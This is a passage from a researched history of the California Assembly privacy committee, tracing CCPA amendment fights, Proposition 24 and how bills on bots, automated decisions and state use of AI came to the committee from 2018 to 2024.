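The CCPA was due to take effect on January 1, 2020, which left one full year for amendments. On February 20, 2019, the committee held a hearing on what to change. Goldman, who testified, estimated the audience at 100 but saw only three legislators stay for most of the hearing.

Chau opened by asking for precise changes that would not weaken the law in the name of cleanup. Jay Obernolte, a Republican member and former software programmer, expected the corrections to take years. Sarah Boot of the California Chamber of Commerce argued that most affected businesses were not technology giants, and that they needed protection from lawsuits and time to correct mistakes. A lawyer for the payments company Square worried that criminals could pose as customers to request their data.

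Privacy advocates wanted a stronger law. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU asked for consent before companies shared data and for a general right to sue. Lee Tien of the EFF supported wider private enforcement because regulators can become too close to the companies they oversee. Stacey Schesser, representing the attorney general's office, also wanted consumers to be able to sue over any violation, and her office called the 30-day correction period a "get out of jail free" card.

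By Goldman's count, only one of 15 speakers during public comment asked the committee to expand the law. Most of the others represented businesses or their associations. Goldman was a strong critic of the CCPA, but the imbalance is plausible because companies facing new costs had more reason to send someone.

Two months later, the committee put CCPA bills first on its April 23 agenda, as a special order of business. The list starts with Chau's AB 25, followed by a bill on customer loyalty programs (AB 846) and two by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, AB 873 and AB 874 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2019). Irwin had asked many of the questions in February, including several about how the law would affect businesses.

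AB 25 was the kind of limited change Chau had asked for. Companies had complained that the word "consumer" covered their own employees. The committee's analysis, *AB 25* (2019), describes a bill that would exempt information an employer collected and used solely in connection with a person's job. According to LegiScan's *CA AB25* (2019), the bill passed the Assembly 77–0 in May and the Senate 40–0 in September, and became law on October 11.

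AB 1760, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have changed the law much more. At the February hearing, Wicks had asked Mactaggart whether he would prefer to require companies to get consent before selling data. He answered that he had chosen an opt-out to avoid a constitutional challenge. According to the committee's *AB 1760* (2019), her bill would nevertheless have required consent from people of any age, and for all sharing of personal information, not just sales. The bill never got out of committee. LegiScan's *CA AB1760* (2020) records that it died on January 31, 2020, the deadline for bills from the previous year to pass their first house.

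The year's results favored business on employee data and consent, but the CCPA's main rights survived. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposed 2020 ballot measure would tighten California data privacy law* (2019) reported that the Legislature sent the governor several privacy bills, none of which made broad changes to the law. An attempt to let consumers sue over more violations failed. Some advocates praised the session because legislators had not weakened the law, while others wanted them to strengthen it. Hertzberg was disappointed and said, "We really missed the opportunity to think big about this."

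### Proposition 24

Mactaggart had already decided to propose another ballot initiative. "They just keep coming," he said of the industry in an interview republished in Piedmont Exedra's *Californians may get to vote on expanded privacy rights*. The new initiative, which became Proposition 24, would expand the CCPA's rights and create a state agency to enforce them.

The committee held an informational hearing on Initiative 1879 on June 12, 2020. The agenda, *Initiative Statute #1879* (2020), began with an overview and a cost estimate from the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on fiscal matters. Members could question the proposal but could not amend it, whereas in 2018 the Legislature had negotiated the text with Mactaggart. Voters approved his version that November.

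Proposition 24 also limited how the Legislature could amend the CCPA. Amendments need only a simple majority in each house, but they must be consistent with the measure's purpose and intent and further it. The committee can still hear bills that strengthen privacy rights or adjust how the law works, including the rules on automated decisions that the measure required the new agency to write. Courts could strike down a bill that weakened those rights, even if both houses had passed it. Business groups had accepted AB 375 largely because legislators could amend it freely, but legislators had that freedom for less than two and a half years.

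## How did bills on artificial intelligence come to the committee under Chau and Gabriel?

The Rules Committee sent bills on artificial intelligence (AI) to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a few at a time from 2018 and in large numbers in 2024, without anyone rewriting the committee's jurisdiction to include AI. The jurisdiction statement on the committee's website still omits AI, but staff treated it as part of the jurisdiction, and the committee's 2023–24 summary lists it first among 13 "areas of jurisdiction".

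Most of the early bills were about the state government's own use of AI. They went to this committee because it oversees the Department of Technology, not because it handles privacy.

### The first hearing and the bot bill

The committee held a hearing on AI before it voted on any AI bill. In the spring of 2018 it met jointly with the Select Committee on Emerging Technologies and Innovation, which Chau also chaired. *Assembly Committees Convenes First Informational Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, a release from his office published by the Arcadia Chamber of Commerce, describes this as the Assembly's first hearing on the subject. The witnesses included people from the Teamsters union, the delivery company Postmates, the software company Adobe, the ACLU, a police chiefs' association and the Department of Technology. The hearing covered jobs, policing and public services as well as privacy.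 Chau said he planned more such meetings "in the months and years ahead".

The first bill was Senator Hertzberg's SB 1001, on bots, which are automated online accounts. Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) describes an early version that would have banned using a bot to mislead people in California without disclosing that it was not a person. It would also have required online platforms to let users report violations, to respond quickly and to send regular reports to the attorney general. CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018) reported that Hertzberg had set up his own labeled Twitter bot to show that bots could be useful when people knew what they were.

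The privacy committee passed SB 1001 by a vote of 7–1 on June 19, 2018, according to California Target Book. Seven Democrats, including Gabriel, voted yes. Obernolte voted no, and the other two Republicans did not vote. The bill then went to the committee on arts, entertainment and internet media. The full Assembly passed it 64–14 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1001*. The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), covers only bots that people use deceptively to promote a sale or influence a vote.

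Staff filed SB 1001 under consumer protection, which fits because the law is about deception and applies whether or not a bot collects anyone's data. Chau put the CCPA's text into AB 375 the week after the committee voted on SB 1001, so the CCPA cannot explain why the committee started working on AI.

Two resolutions suggest that referrals changed later. In 2018 the Legislature adopted a resolution by Kevin Kiley, the committee's vice chair, supporting the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a 2017 conference. The committee's summary for that session does not list the resolution, so the Rules Committee probably sent it elsewhere. When Assemblymember Josh Hoover proposed a resolution on the same principles in the 2023–24 session, it went to the privacy committee.

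### AI in state government

The next group of bills grew out of a report by the Little Hoover Commission, an independent body that reviews how the state government works. In November 2018 it warned that California had no clear leadership on AI and made nine recommendations, including an AI commission and a chief AI officer in every state agency. Four bills reached the privacy committee in the spring of 2019:

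- AB 976, by Chau, would have set up an eight-member commission to advise the state on trying out AI in public services.
- AB 459, by Kiley, would have had that commission recommend minimum standards for the state's use of AI.
- AB 594, by Assemblymember Rudy Salas, would have put a chief AI officer in the Department of Technology and created another advisory commission.
- AB 1576, by Assemblymember Ian Calderon, would have set up a state working group on AI in business, according to Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1576* (2019).

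Daylami's analyses linked these bills to the Department of Technology. In *AB 976* (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2019), she argued that the department's director belonged on the new commission because the department already advised the governor on technology. In *AB 594* (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2019), she made a similar case for placing the chief AI officer in the department. She also asked the bills' authors to coordinate to avoid duplicate commissions.

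No definition of AI, including the Little Hoover Commission's, had won general acceptance. Daylami thought AB 976 could leave the term undefined because the commission it proposed would only give advice. She expected the lack of a definition to matter more in later bills that regulated agencies or companies.

AB 976 had Republican co-authors and no registered opposition. LegiScan's *CA AB976* shows that it passed the privacy committee 11–0 and the Assembly 78–0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee stopped it on August 30, 2019. Kiley's bill, which could take effect only if AB 976 did, had already failed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in May, according to Plural Policy.

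AB 594 reached the governor in a much smaller form. The final text, California Legislature's *AB 594* (2019), would have had the Department of Technology adopt guidelines on the ethical use of AI and on using it to benefit workers, among other topics. LegiScan's *Votes* lists no votes against it in either house. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing in *AB 594 Veto Message* (2019) that the department was already responsible for evaluating AI and that a new Future of Work Commission was studying AI's effect on jobs. The department's existing role had also helped bring the bill to the committee.

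### Facial recognition and automated decisions

In February 2020 Chau turned from the state's use of AI to its use by business. His AB 2269 covered automated decision systems, meaning software that makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions about people. According to Inside Privacy's *California Introduces Bill to Regulate Automated Decision Systems*, the bill would have required any business that provided a program or device using such a system to test it continually for bias and assess its impact.

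Of the early AI bills, AB 2269 had the closest formal connection to the CCPA. Its official digest, reproduced by Plural Policy, begins with rights in the CCPA, and the bill would have put its rules in the same part of the Civil Code. It never got a hearing. LegiScan's *CA AB2269* records that the Rules Committee referred it to the privacy committee on April 24, 2020, early in the pandemic, and that it died there.

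Less than a month after introducing AB 2269, Chau brought his two committees together again for a hearing on facial recognition. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2019/20 Oversight & Informational Hearings* lists the hearing under March 10, 2020, and gives its topic as the technology's "promises and challenges", a phrase also used in the title of the 2018 hearing. Facial recognition is both an AI issue and a privacy issue, since the software identifies people from images of their faces. In 2023–24, staff classified three bills on police use of facial recognition under law enforcement rather than AI.

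Chau tried again with AB 13 in the next session. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which joined a business coalition against AB 13, said the bill was originally identical to AB 2269 (CDIA, 2021). With amendments on March 25, 2021, Chau turned it from a bill on business products into one on what the state buys. California Legislature's *2021 Bill Text CA A.B. 13* (2021) shows the subject line changing from "personal rights" to "public contracts" and the new rules moving from the Civil Code to the Public Contract Code.

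The amended bill covered "high-risk" systems, such as those affecting someone's legal rights, health or job. A company bidding for a state contract would have had to explain how its system worked and what it had done to test for discrimination. The agency would have had to report to the Department of Technology within ten days of awarding the contract on how it planned to use the system and limit unfair results. The department would have published both documents. When comparing bids, agencies would also have had to consider each bidder's precautions against discrimination as well as its price.

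In the committee's *AB 13* (2021), senior consultant Landon Klein gave an example of what could go wrong without such checks. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Many had to pay heavy fines or lost their homes, and fewer than 8% of the charges held up on appeal.

Twenty-six business groups opposed AB 13, arguing that it was broad enough to cover a pocket calculator, which takes in two numbers and gives back one. Klein answered that the bill applied to systems whose output had fewer dimensions than their input. Adding a one-inch string to a two-inch string gives a length, like the inputs, so by his reading a calculator would not count. He accepted that contractors and agencies might need more guidance on which systems the bill covered.

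The committee passed AB 13 by 9–0 on April 8, at a hearing where Sara Jordan, an expert from the Future of Privacy Forum, testified (FPF 2021). The bill then stalled in the Senate. CalChamber (2021) credited business opposition with stopping it that year, and legislators later replaced its text with language on an unrelated subject.

### Gabriel's two years

AI was not a priority when Gabriel took over in 2022. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's agenda for April 19, 2022 lists 25 bills, and none has AI or automated decisions in its title. Several are about children or social media. AB 2273, by Wicks, proposed a design code to protect children using online services, and became law that year. Gabriel's AB 2486 would have created an Office for the Protection of Children Online. Two other bills were about the transparency of online platforms and cyberbullying among students.

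Gabriel also had a bill on the agenda, AB 2677, to update the Information Practices Act of 1977, which governs how state agencies handle personal information. It was the kind of bill the committee was created to hear. LegiScan's *CA AB2677* shows that it passed the committee 10–0, the Assembly 73–0 and the Senate 40–0, but Newsom vetoed it on September 19, 2022.

AB 1651, from the same year, would have limited how employers monitored workers and used automated systems to make decisions about them. The Rules Committee sent it first to Labor and Employment, which passed it 5–2 on April 20 and sent it on to the privacy committee, according to TrackBill. The bill did not become law. AB 594 had gone to the same two committees in the opposite order, so bills on AI and work did not always go to the privacy committee first.

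Three AI bills reached the committee in 2023, the first year after the release of ChatGPT. One was SB 721, the working-group bill that legislators later turned into a housing bill. AB 302, by Assemblymember Chris Ward, became law and required the Department of Technology to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302* called for annual reports to two committees, including the Assembly privacy committee.

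AB 302's definition of an automated decision system, a computational process that issues "simplified output", comes almost word for word from Chau's AB 13.

The third bill, Bauer-Kahan's AB 331, was much more ambitious. It covered automated tools that were a controlling factor in decisions on jobs, housing, health care, loans, education and other important parts of life. Even a system that scheduled shifts for fast-food workers would probably have counted. Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 331* (2023), the analysis for Gabriel's hearing on April 11, sets out the main duties:

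- Developers and users of these tools would assess their impact every year and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department.
- People would be told when a tool was helping to decide something important about them.
- They could ask for an alternative if the tool made the decision alone and an alternative was technically feasible.
- Nobody could use a tool that contributed to unlawful discrimination, and people could sue over violations from 2026.

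Nineteen trade associations opposed the bill. They argued that annual assessments would burden small businesses, that companies could not tell what would count as a violation, and that a hospital could hardly give notice in an emergency. Jith Meganathan, who wrote the analysis, agreed that the author might need to clarify what counted as a violation and make an exception for emergencies. The committee passed the bill, but it died in Assembly Appropriations. Bauer-Kahan brought back a similar proposal as AB 2930 in 2024. She did so again in 2025 with AB 1018, according to the privacy committee's *AB 1018* (2025).

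Meganathan's analysis also shows that AB 331 was far from a privacy bill. Bauer-Kahan based it on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which has five principles: safe systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice, and access to a human alternative. AB 331 put four of them into practice and left out data privacy because, Meganathan wrote, that had already been "the subject of extensive prior legislation". The committee's earlier work had dealt with privacy, so Bauer-Kahan could concentrate on the other four principles.

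### The automated-decision rules under the privacy law

Proposition 24 directly connects privacy law to AI policy. It required the new California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on people's rights to get information about a business's automated decisions and to opt out of them.

The agency was still working on the rules when the committee heard AB 331, and the Civil Rights Department was writing its own. Opponents of the bill warned that businesses could face conflicting requirements from the new law and two state agencies. Meganathan suggested that Bauer-Kahan clarify where her bill ended and the agencies' rules began. The privacy agency's rules won final approval in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the part on automated decisions.

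Voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020, too late to explain the first AI referrals. The committee had passed the bot bill more than two years earlier, and Chau had introduced AB 2269 nine months earlier. The proposition did strengthen the committee's claim to later bills on automated decisions, since those bills could overlap with a law the committee already handled.

### How much the workload changed

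The 2017–18 summary has no AI category. In the 2023–24 summary, staff counted 25 AI bills and four resolutions. The category counts for that session add up to 148 bills, about 17% of them on AI.

That average combines two very different years. The figures for 2023, Gabriel's last year as chair, are the full-session figures minus those for 2024.

| Year | AI bills | All bills, by category | AI share |
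|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 67 | 4% |
| 2024 | 22 | 81 | 27% |

In 2023 the committee received fewer AI bills than the four it had considered in the spring of 2019. The number jumped in 2024, under Bauer-Kahan. The size of the jump is uncertain because the summary gives totals of 25 AI bills and four resolutions, but its own list has 32 bills and three resolutions. All seven extra bills are from 2024, so correcting the count would make the increase from 2023 larger.

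### Did privacy work lead to AI work?

One explanation is that the committee became the Assembly's expert on personal data, and then received AI bills because AI systems depend on data. A way to test this is to sort the 11 AI bills described above by the part of the committee's jurisdiction that best fits each one.

| Best fit | Bills |
|---|---|
| State technology | AB 459, AB 594, AB 976, AB 1576, AB 13, AB 302, SB 721 |
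| Personal data | AB 2269, AB 1651 |
| Consumer protection | SB 1001 |
| No clear fit | AB 331 |

Some of these placements are debatable. AB 1576 was about AI in business, but it would have worked through the state agency that contains the Department of Technology. AB 13 started as a copy of AB 2269 and would be in the second row if Chau had not amended it. State technology would still be the largest group if both bills were moved. The Rules Committee does not have to explain its referrals, so a bill's subject is only indirect evidence of why the committee sent it where it did.

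The Senate split these bills between two committees, sending AB 976 to Governmental Organization and SB 1001 and AB 2677 to Judiciary. In the Assembly, all three went to the privacy committee. Atkins had put personal data, state technology and consumer protection under one chair in 2014, so an AI bill could go to the committee under any of those subjects. That breadth probably mattered more than expertise in privacy alone.

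Privacy law still influenced how the committee approached AI. Klein noted that AB 13's definitions seemed to come partly from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which requires similar assessments for risky uses of data. Threatening personal information was one way a system could qualify as "high-risk" under the bill.

By 2024, few of the AI bills depended on any of these connections. Of the 32 on the committee's list, only AB 3204 was mainly about personal data. It would have registered companies that used such data to train AI. Five others were about sexual images. Staff listed at least one more AI bill, on minors, under the CCPA heading instead, so the AI list somewhat understates the overlap with privacy. But most of these bills seem to have gone to the committee simply because they were about AI.

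Continuity among the members helped bring AI bills to the committee. Gabriel and Irwin both voted for the bot bill in 2018, and Bauer-Kahan was on the committee when it considered the AI bills of 2019 and AB 13, before she wrote AB 331. In 2023–24, however, other legislators wrote most of the 32 AI bills on the committee's list. Its 2024 members wrote only nine, and Bauer-Kahan wrote five of those.

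The staff changed more than the members did. Nichole Rocha, listed earlier as Nichole Rapier, had worked for the committee since Chau's first full session as chair and was its chief consultant in 2021 and 2022. Klein worked under her. Meganathan came from the Assembly Judiciary Committee, whose *2021-2022 Bill Summary* lists him as counsel. But his analysis of AB 331 repeats Klein's account of the Michigan fraud system almost word for word, so some of the committee's earlier work on AI remained in use after the people who did it had left. None of these three consultants was on the committee's staff list for 2024, when the number of AI bills jumped.
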